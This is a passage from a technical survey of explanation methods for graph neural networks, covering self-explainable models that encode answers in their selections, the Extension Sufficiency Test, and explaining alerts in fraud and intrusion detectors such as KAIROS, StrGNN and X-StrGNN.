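If the selected edges contain what the model needs, running the model again on only those edges should produce the same selection. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* studies why the second pass often drops some edges and adds others. The extractor computes its scores from messages passed through the graph, so weakening some edges changes the messages and can change the scores of other edges. On BA-2Motifs, edges in the planted patterns mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some remaining edges changed.

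The paper's remedy is to lower each score in proportion to how much it changes. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 and then 0.3, while another scores 0.7 both times. At a correction strength of 1, the first falls to 0.8 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and the second stays at 0.7, which reverses their order. The correction takes only one extra pass.

A strong size penalty makes the scores of even the important edges unstable. SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs was about 95% to 97% with weaker penalties but fell to 81% with the strongest. At that setting, the scores of the pattern's edges also depended heavily on their surroundings.

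### When the smallest selection is informative

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that, with these penalties, the loss of models like SMGNN and GSAT is lowest when the selection is the smallest subgraph with the same label as the full graph. The proof assumes that the extractor gives only all-or-nothing scores, the whole model is always accurate, and the classifier would label any graph correctly, including a fragment.

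This works well if the label depends on whether a pattern is present, because the smallest such subgraph is the pattern itself. For other tasks, the explanation can be ambiguous. Suppose one model checks whether a payment network contains at least one transfer, and another checks whether every account has one. For both, any single transfer with its two accounts is a smallest subgraph, so a reader can't tell from the explanation which check a model performs.

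The proof also assumes that the classifier is right about every fragment. A real classifier learns only from the fragments the extractor passes to it, so training can produce any convention between extractor and classifier that gives correct answers.

### A code for the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, show how badly this can turn out. They use graphs with up to 100 red and blue nodes, connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph contains the green and the violet node, so their presence carries no information about the label. Yet this model is always right:

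- The extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "negative" for green and "positive" for violet.

The extractor does all the counting, and its selection only encodes the answer. A reader of the explanation would conclude that green nodes matter, although the model decided by comparing red and blue. Swapping green and violet in both parts gives another perfect model with the opposite explanations.

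Edges can serve as a code in the same way. Suppose every account pays a monthly fee and receives monthly interest. An extractor could examine all 400 transfers, then select the fee if the transfers look suspicious and the interest if they don't. The investigator would see the monthly fee as the reason for the alert.

Size penalties favour such codes. In a graph with 30 blue and 20 red nodes, a selection must contain at least 21 blue nodes to guarantee the answer no matter which other nodes are deleted. SMGNN and GSAT penalise a selection of 21 blue nodes 21 times as heavily as the violet node alone.

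### The theorem and its assumptions

Azzolin and colleagues prove that codes of this kind can be optimal under four assumptions:

- The label is a fixed function of the graph.
- The extractor gives each node a score of either 1 or one fixed lower value, which is 0 in SMGNN and r in GSAT.
- The explanation is never empty.
- Every graph contains the same set of single nodes, one for each class, called an anchor set.

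An extractor and a classifier can then reach the lowest possible expected loss by using the anchor nodes as a code, in GSAT, SMGNN, LRI, CAL and GMT-lin. For the models that penalise the selection, this is because every prediction is correct and fully confident, so the classification loss is zero, and no non-empty selection is smaller than one node. A second theorem covers codes made of larger subgraphs that needn't appear in every graph. If these subgraphs are no larger than the real pattern, selecting them gives a loss no higher than selecting the pattern.

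Miao and colleagues had offered a guarantee that selecting a subgraph is optimal under GSAT's objective if the subgraph and the label determine each other. But the green-or-violet selection also meets this condition, so the guarantee doesn't rule out codes.

The theorem shows that codes can be optimal, but not that training will find them. It also requires an extractor that can compute the answer. GISST, an older design, computes scores directly from raw features, so it can't count the colours in the whole graph. This simplicity also limits its usefulness, and *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* excluded it from two tests with planted patterns because it couldn't extract meaningful explanations.

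### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Standard scores can miss these codes. For example, suppose a graph has 30 red nodes and 20 blue nodes, and the explanation is its green node. To compute Fid−, a tester keeps only the green node. Having no red or blue nodes counts as a tie, so the extractor selects green again, the answer stays negative, and the explanation passes as sufficient. To compute Fid+, the tester deletes the green node. The extractor can then no longer send its code, so the classifier outputs 0.5 and the explanation passes as necessary. Tests that delete only edges also miss the code, because the label depends on node colours.

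Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation R and considers every way of removing other parts of the graph:

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

Here d measures the change in output, and f is the whole model, including the extractor. Taking the maximum instead of an average prevents many harmless changes from hiding a decisive one.

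Trying every G′ would take too long, so the test samples them. It drops each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then drops each remaining edge outside the explanation with the same probability. The comparisons of faithfulness tests used at most 50 samples per graph. The test rejects an explanation if the predicted class changes or becomes highly uncertain in any sample.

In the graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, a sample has a 6% chance of containing more blue nodes than red ones. When it does, the extractor selects violet and the answer changes. The chance of at least one such sample in 50 is 95%.

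### What ordinary training produced

Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their normal losses on four tasks. Each sentence in the sentiment task contained one added comma and one added full stop, both without edges. The last column describes explanations from a single training run.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | Typical selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
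| Colours | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.0% | one red or one blue node |
| Colours | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | 27.7% | the violet node, or one blue node |
| Colours | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | the digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | 50.7% | common atoms |
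| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | 61.9% | common atoms |
| Sentiment | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | the whole sentence |
| Sentiment | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | punctuation or common words |
| Sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | emotional words |

EST rejected about half or more of the explanations in seven of the ten cases. DIR was too inaccurate on digits and molecules to include.

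DIR and SMGNN produced the clearest codes. In one run on the colour task, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones. The theorem excludes empty explanations, but an empty selection is an even simpler code. Fid− rejected none of the explanations for the negative graphs, while EST rejected 99% of them.

GSAT failed differently on the colour task. It usually selected a single node of the more common colour, which is relevant but doesn't show that the model had to compare all the red and blue nodes. GNNExplainer made the same mistake when it kept one black edge to explain a model that had counted all the black edges.

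Some of the high rates reflect settings that strongly favoured short explanations. The experimenters cut the share of the graph that DIR selects from 50% to 1% on the colour task and from 60% to 10% on sentences, and they strengthened SMGNN's penalties on every task except sentiment. They left GSAT's settings unchanged, so such changes can't account for its rates of 59% and 65%. On digits, GSAT found the relevant part of the graph and SMGNN selected the background, so a user can't tell from good accuracy alone which kind of explanation to expect. Model providers can also deliberately produce explanations that hide what a model relies on.

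### False alarms and missed codes

EST can reject a faithful explanation because of a single odd output on a sampled graph that is unlike the training data. Sampling damages the graph heavily. An edge between two nodes outside the explanation survives only one time in eight, because both nodes and the edge itself must survive. Azzolin and colleagues accept some wrong rejections in order to miss fewer misleading explanations.

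They checked how often the tests wrongly reject an explanation, using models whose explanations contained all the relevant information by construction. EST rejected about 1% of these explanations on the colour task and 1% to 7% on digits. A sufficiency test that swaps in the rest of another graph rejected 35% to 93%. They ran no such check on molecules, where random deletion can leave fragments that make no chemical sense, so the high rejection rates there are harder to interpret.

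The number of samples also matters. If a graph has 40 red and 10 blue nodes, the chance that a sample reverses the majority is about 3 in a million, so 50 samples will almost never expose the code. Sampling can also miss a code that Fid− detects. With 40 blue and 10 red nodes, keeping only the violet node changes the answer to negative, but random samples will nearly always leave blue in the majority. A tester can avoid this gap by always running the model once on the explanation alone, which adds one model call.

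EST doesn't detect surplus edges. GSAT's explanations of sentiment had a rejection rate of zero because they contained the whole sentence, which left nothing to remove. EST also doesn't detect missing alternatives, so an explanation of the original three-transfer alert that lists only *a* would pass.

### A separate channel for counting

A subgraph is a poor way to explain a comparison of totals, even if the model doesn't use a code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* therefore adds a second channel to GSAT and SMGNN. This channel sums the features of all the nodes and applies a linear rule whose weights people can read. A small network then combines the two channels.

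On a similar task with only red and blue nodes, both combined models reached 100% accuracy. They relied on the linear rule, whose weights showed the comparison between the colours. Switching off the rule reduced accuracy to 50%, while switching off the subgraph channel left it at 99% or more. On graphs structured differently from those in training, the combined SMGNN still reached 100%, compared with 85% for the original.

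In a fraud detector, such a channel could show that the number of transfers raised the score, instead of selecting a few transfers to represent hundreds. This kind of channel helps only where a simple total captures part of the task. The experiments didn't test whether the subgraph channel could still use a code.

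## Explaining alerts in fraud and intrusion detection

Most of the experiments so far used molecules, citation networks or synthetic graphs, where a model sorts items into known classes. Fraud and intrusion detectors often have few confirmed cases to learn from, so many learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alert when something departs from it. This makes their alerts harder to explain.

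### From surprising events to an alert

*PROVEX* explains alerts from KAIROS, an intrusion detector that reads a computer's log as a graph of programs, files and network connections. KAIROS predicts each event's type, such as read, write or execute, from the earlier activity of the two items involved. The prediction error is the event's anomaly score. KAIROS adds up these scores within 15-minute windows and marks a window as anomalous if the total passes a threshold. It then links anomalous windows that involve the same items and raises an alert if their combined score passes a second threshold.

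In the test, an attack lasted from 11:00 to 12:15 and covered five windows. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 had an unusually high error. *PROVEX* explains at most 25 events per window, or 125 in total, which is about 1% of those with a high error. Even perfect explanations of these events would not show how much the others contributed to the alert.

Explaining an error also differs from explaining a prediction. Suppose the model gave a probability of 1% to the type of event that actually occurred. If the error is −log p, the anomaly score is 4.6, and raising the probability to 50% would lower it to 0.7. An explainer that looks for edges supporting the true type therefore finds the ones that make the event look normal. *PROVEX* avoids this in its version of GraphMask, which looks for edges that reproduce the original error. But its other two explainers, GNNExplainer and the new VA-TGExplainer, target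 the true event type, so they may favour evidence against the alert. The comprehensiveness of 0.82 is also hard to interpret, because *PROVEX* defines comprehensiveness once as a drop in the anomaly score and once as a drop in the model's probability. These move in opposite directions if the probability is that of the true type.

### Missing edges

Sometimes the anomaly is that an expected event did not happen. Suppose a detector adds 4 points to a company account's score when the monthly salary payments stop and 1 point for a payment abroad, with an alert threshold of 3. An account that has stopped paying salaries and has made one payment abroad scores 5. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both assign 1 point to the payment abroad. The other 4 points are the score of the empty graph, which neither method assigns to any edge. An investigator who sees only the list of edges would think the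 payment abroad caused the alert, although the alert would remain without it.

Explainers that can add edges, such as *ATEX-CF* and the methods that Villia and colleagues compared, could in principle find the missing salaries. But they have far more changes to search. An account with 400 transfers allows 400 single deletions, while a network of 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible pairs, even before counting different amounts and dates. Many added payments would also clear the alert even though nobody expected them. A bank could limit the search to payments that the account used to make regularly.

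### StrGNN, from snapshots to a score

*Structural Temporal Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced StrGNN, which detects anomalous new links from the recent history around them. StrGNN divides the record into snapshots, for example one graph per day. To assess a link between nodes u and v, it takes the current snapshot and several earlier ones, usually five in total, and keeps only u, v and their direct neighbours in each.

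StrGNN then labels every node by its position relative to the edge's two ends, u and v. The ends themselves get the label 1, and a node linked to both gets 2. A node one step from one end and two steps from the other gets 3, and a node with no path to one of the ends gets 0. These labels are the node features, so StrGNN uses the shape of the neighbourhood but not an account's age or country.

Three GCN layers process each labelled snapshot. A pooling step ranks the nodes by a learned score and keeps a fixed number, so every snapshot's summary is the same size. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a memory as it processes a sequence, takes the summaries from oldest to newest. A final layer turns the final memory state into the probability that the link is anomalous.

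In an example from Cai and colleagues, a new link between two nodes is anomalous because their neighbours had no contact in the previous three snapshots. If the neighbours had been in increasingly frequent contact, the same link would look normal. The evidence is again a lack of edges, so an edge mask has little to highlight.

StrGNN trains on artificial anomalies because real ones are rare. Cai and colleagues take a real link, replace one end with a random node, and keep the new pair if it doesn't occur in the normal graph. The detector learns to tell real links from random ones, so a faithful explanation of an alert can only show why the link looks random. In a company network of 109 computers, StrGNN detected all 82 attack events at its best settings but also raised 164 false alerts, two-thirds of the total.

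### X-StrGNN and its training objective

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, August 2026) adds an explainer called X-StrGNN, which produces two masks for each alert. One weights every edge in the neighbourhoods, and the other weights each of the five summaries that the GRU takes as input. The edge mask suppresses messages, so node degrees don't change.

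When every weight is 1, the detector's output is unchanged, and its AUROC is 0.875 with or without the explainer. This is useful for a company that has already approved its detector, but it is true of any explainer that doesn't change the model, so it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful.

As in PGExplainer, one shared network produces the masks for all links. To weight an edge, it reads the GCN's numbers for the edge's two ends and for u and v, together with the snapshot's position in the sequence. A separate part of the network weights the snapshots. The loss is

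N(m) + λ₁ · max(0, κ − N(1 − m)) + λ₂ · max(0, κ − N(g)) + R

where N is −log of the probability of the detector's original prediction under a given mask, m is the edge mask, and g is a mask that silences the snapshot the explainer considers most important. The settings are λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 3 and κ = 2.

The first term trains the edge mask for sufficiency, the second trains it for necessity, and the third trains the snapshot weights for necessity. R keeps the average edge weight near 20%, pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and smooths the snapshot weights over time.

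To build g, the method converts the explainer's five snapshot scores into shares that add up to 1. Each snapshot gets a weight of 1 minus the ratio of its share to the largest share. Shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become weights of 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Raising one snapshot's share lowers the others, so the explainer can't score all of them as decisive.

The necessity terms reach zero only when the probability of the original prediction falls to e⁻², or 13.5%. A drop that large is probably impossible for many links. With two classes, the predicted class starts at 50% or more, and masking all the evidence lowers its probability by only 32.6 percentage points on average.

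### Defects in the published code

Before measuring anything, Nekka and colleagues repaired five defects in StrGNN's published code. The code calculated two of its accuracy scores for the normal links instead of the anomalous ones. It also left the link being judged in its own neighbourhood, which leaked information about the answer. Training and testing used different time windows, and the code was written for computers with an Nvidia graphics processor.

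The fifth defect scrambled the order of the GRU's input. Suppose there are two features, A and B, and three snapshots, with the values stored as A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. The GRU should read (A1, B1), then (A2, B2), then (A3, B3). The published code instead cut the list into consecutive pairs, giving (A1, A2), (A3, B1) and (B2, B3). An explanation that named the second step would refer to a mixture of the third and first snapshots, so it could be faithful to the software and still point an analyst to the wrong day. Anyone using the original code would have to fix this and retrain the detector before X-StrGNN could identify a snapshot.

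### Comparing the explainers

The experiment used 59,835 messages between 1,899 students at the University of California, Irvine. The data have no known anomalies, so Nekka and colleagues injected random links until these made up about 10% of the 1,653 test links. They ran each explainer with three random seeds and kept the top 20% of the edges.

| Explainer | Fid+ | Fid− | Combined fidelity | Decisive snapshot | Stability | Milliseconds per alert |
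|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.228 | 0.820 | 0.201 | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.656 | 0.340 | 1.842 | 0.405 | 1.79 |
| Separate mask for each alert | 0.337 | 0.556 | 0.383 | 0.836 | 0.538 | 177.97 |
| Shared network, sufficiency only | 0.221 | 0.800 | 0.209 | 1.081 | 0.863 | 0.63 |
| X-StrGNN | 0.317 | 0.739 | 0.286 | 1.601 | 0.913 | 0.66 |

Combined fidelity is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. The decisive-snapshot score is the effect of silencing the snapshot the explainer picks, divided by the effect of silencing a random one, so guessing should score about 1. Stability is the correlation between an explainer's edge rankings before and after a slight change to the input.

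Gradient times input, which needs no training, scores higher than X-StrGNN on combined fidelity. It is also better at identifying the decisive snapshot, which is surprising because X-StrGNN trains on nearly the same operation that this test uses. Optimising a separate mask for each alert finds the best edges but is worse than guessing at identifying the decisive snapshot.

The differences in fidelity are also smaller than they look, because the table divides Fid+ and Fid− by 0.326, the average drop in probability when all the evidence is removed. Without this division, removing X-StrGNN's top edges lowers the probability by about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for random edges and 0.11 for gradient times input.

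Nekka and colleagues treat differences of less than two standard deviations as ties. X-StrGNN's combined fidelity has a standard deviation of 0.078 across seeds, so by this rule it ties with both random edges, which it leads by 0.085, and gradient times input, which it trails. Its decisive-snapshot score has a standard deviation of 0.364, so its lead of 0.63 over guessing is also a tie. The scores for gradient times input barely vary, and it clearly beats random selection on both measures. A bank would normally train X-StrGNN only once and wouldn't know whether it had one of the better or worse versions.

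The paper claims one improvement for X-StrGNN under this rule. Its decisive-snapshot score was 0.519 higher, or 2.3 standard deviations, than that of the version trained only for sufficiency. Three seeds are few for such a claim. The comparison also lacks a baseline that always names the latest snapshot, which could score well if the GRU relies mostly on recent input.

### Stability and speed

X-StrGNN has the highest stability, but the table also shows that stability is weak evidence of faithfulness. The version trained only for sufficiency has a stability of 0.863, although its edges are hardly better than random ones. When Nekka and colleagues replaced the trained detector with a randomly initialised one, X-StrGNN's new rankings still had a correlation of 0.272 with the old ones. They expected this because the explainer keeps its own trained weights, but it means that part of the ranking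 doesn't depend on what the detector learned.

They also consider 178 milliseconds per alert too slow for explaining a whole list of alerts, but the alert volumes in *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) suggest otherwise. It reports that a typical security centre may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false, and that a team of ten can handle only about 300 of the thousands that arrive each day. Explaining 17,000 alerts would take 11 seconds with X-StrGNN, 30 seconds with gradient times input and 50 minutes with separate masks. Analysts' time is much scarcer than computer time, so it would make sense to use separate masks to choose the edges and gradient times input to choose the snapshot.

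### Dual spatial-temporal attribution

StrGNN looks back only five snapshots. AddGraph, an older detector, keeps a memory for every node, so its scores can depend on much older events. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) explains AddGraph's alerts in three parts, also on the student messages. It uses the absolute value of gradient times input for the current edges, the detector's own attention weights for the two most recent snapshots, and the gradient of the score with respect to the stored memory for the five snapshots before those.

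The third part had some success. In a counterfactual test, the snapshot it identified changed the score by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.074 for a random one. For injected anomalies that the detector flagged with confidence, the figures were 0.332 and 0.125. The test covered ten links in each of four groups, with two seeds, so the averages are rough.

The edge part of the explanations has a "Fidelity+" of 1.00 for confidently flagged anomalies. Despite its name, this score measures sufficiency, and it is almost guaranteed to be high here because nodes average only 1.75 links per snapshot, so a list of five neighbours often includes everything nearby. A plain gradient also scored 1.00. For a suspicious link between users 17 and 1199, the explanation listed only those two users. The link probably stood out because neither user had any related contacts, which is another case of missing edges.

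The attention weights added little because they were nearly equal for the two snapshots. A complete explanation took 10.1 seconds, so explaining 17,000 alerts would take about 48 hours.

### Payment fraud

Studies of financial detectors sometimes use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with known fraud. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) trained attention-based GNNs on about 4.5 million synthetic transfers that include planted laundering rings. They then used GNNExplainer to explain a transfer in a ring and compared the transfers it listed with the ring's other transfers. They measured overlap as the share of transfers on either list that appeared on both. For the best detector, GNNExplainer's average overlap was 21.4%, compared with 10.5% for attention weights and 1.0% for random transfers.

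This overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the detector may have recognised a laundering transfer without using the rest of its ring. The results support this reading, since the same explainer's overlap averaged 11.5% for the weakest detector, 14.0% for a larger one and 21.4% for the most accurate. Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that the best detector has the most faithful explanations, but that detector may simply use more of each ring.

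The test also favored the explainer by giving it the size of the correct answer and ignoring parts of a ring outside the detector's range. For one type of ring, only 24% of the transfers were within range, and for another type none were, so the averages exclude that type. Each type contributed only five transfers.

A detector may also gain nothing from the graph. In *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, Uddin (2026) linked each of 590,540 card payments to earlier payments with the same card, or with the same region and type of product. A GNN with these links did no better on later payments than the same network without them. The payment data already included summaries such as the number of recent payments with the card, which may have made the links redundant. The explanations covered 445 columns of payment data but no edges, so they don't show whether the GNN used the links. A bank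 could run the same comparison before adding edge explanations to its detector.

The laundering study found the opposite. Its best GNN had an area under the precision-recall curve of 64.9%, compared with 38.5% for a model without a graph. But the laundering in those data consists of planted graph patterns, which favours a graph model.

An explanation can also amount to guilt by association. *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025) analyses a cryptocurrency network in which the explanation for one wallet centres on a single fraudulent transaction linked to five non-fraudulent wallets. With further edges removed, the model still gave the wallet a 96% probability of fraud. The remaining graph was therefore sufficient for the prediction, but this doesn't show that the fraudulent transaction was necessary. An investigator would also want to know whether the wallet's owner was involved in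 that transaction.

### Network traffic and system logs

Galli, Venturi and colleagues tested four explainers on network traffic in *Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). The test was indirect, and only integrated gradients beat random scores on both datasets.

*PROVEX* tested its explanations more directly by removing single edges from the log of the attack. In that attack, a web server started a command shell, which wrote a file and then contacted an outside address. Removing these three events one at a time lowered the anomaly score by 78%, 52% and 41%, and each removal ended the alert. Removing events the explainer had ranked low changed the score by 3% or less.

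This is good evidence that the detector used all three events. But the drops add up to 171%, so the events probably work together, like transfers a and b in the variant of the three-transfer detector. An analyst who saw only the first result might conclude that the shell accounts for 78% of the alert and the other events for the remaining 22%. The test also covers only one attack.

Wu and colleagues look for the smallest set of log events whose removal ends an alert. Their system, PROVX (unrelated to *PROVEX*), learns a mask much as CF-GNNExplainer does and returns the highest-ranked events. The analyst chooses how many. In one example, a browser extension called a shell and started a malicious program. Removing both events together ended the alert, while removing any of several other sets of events did not.

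Suppressing the selected events ended 45.74% of alerts on average. This figure may overstate the importance of the edges, because the test also suppresses the features of the programs and files they connect. An alert could end because the detector no longer has information about what kind of program was involved. For the remaining alerts, the search may have missed a suitable set of events, or the analyst's limit may have been too low.

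### Why the detector fired and what really happened

Wu and colleagues warn that an intervention that changes the detector's output wouldn't necessarily stop the real attack. The detector processes only a record of events, so deleting an event from this record can end the alert while the attacker's program continues to run.

An explanation can be faithful even when the alert is false. After the attack in the *PROVEX* test, KAIROS flagged rare but harmless maintenance work, and the explanation correctly listed the unusual events behind the score. That list could help an analyst dismiss the alert, but it could also make the false alert more convincing because the events look suspicious.

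An alert can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose investigators look into the original three-transfer account and find that c was fraudulent and that a and b were harmless. A faithful explanation of the alert lists a and b, while a report on the fraud lists c. The bank needs both, because only by comparing them can it see that the detector would have missed the fraud if c had arrived alone.

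Some recent systems produce the second kind of report. *FRACTION* (2026) has a language model explore the records around a suspicious item and tie each claim about fraud to a record that people can check. This protects against invented evidence, but a genuine record may have had no effect on the detector's score. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, retrieved evidence and decision rules led to the outcome. It also tests whether disagreement between the detector and an AI investigator can identify cases that a person should review. In the three-transfer case, an investigator who found that a and b were harmless could use this reconstruction to see that the alert and the evidence of fraud concerned different transfers.

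### Tests with analysts

*PROVEX* reports favourable feedback from colleagues but no experiment with analysts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a suitable design for one. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four kinds of explanation. The order varied between participants so that practice wouldn't favour one kind. The study measured time, mental effort, trust, and accuracy against answers that two senior analysts had checked beforehand.

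*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that selects which features of an intrusion alert a person should look at. Participants judged 65.4% of alerts correctly without the assistant and 86.5% with its selection. When they could also add their own features, accuracy fell to 65.4%. The percentages match 34, 45 and 34 correct answers out of 52, which would mean 13 people judging four alerts in each condition. None of the participants worked as security analysts, and the explanations covered features rather than edges.

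Participants made far fewer mistakes with the assistant's selection, yet their average trust rating was 4.95 with it and 5.23 without the assistant. This difference is small compared with the variation between people, but it suggests that analysts' trust ratings for an explanation are a poor substitute for checking their decisions. A study of edge explanations would also have to test their faithfulness separately.
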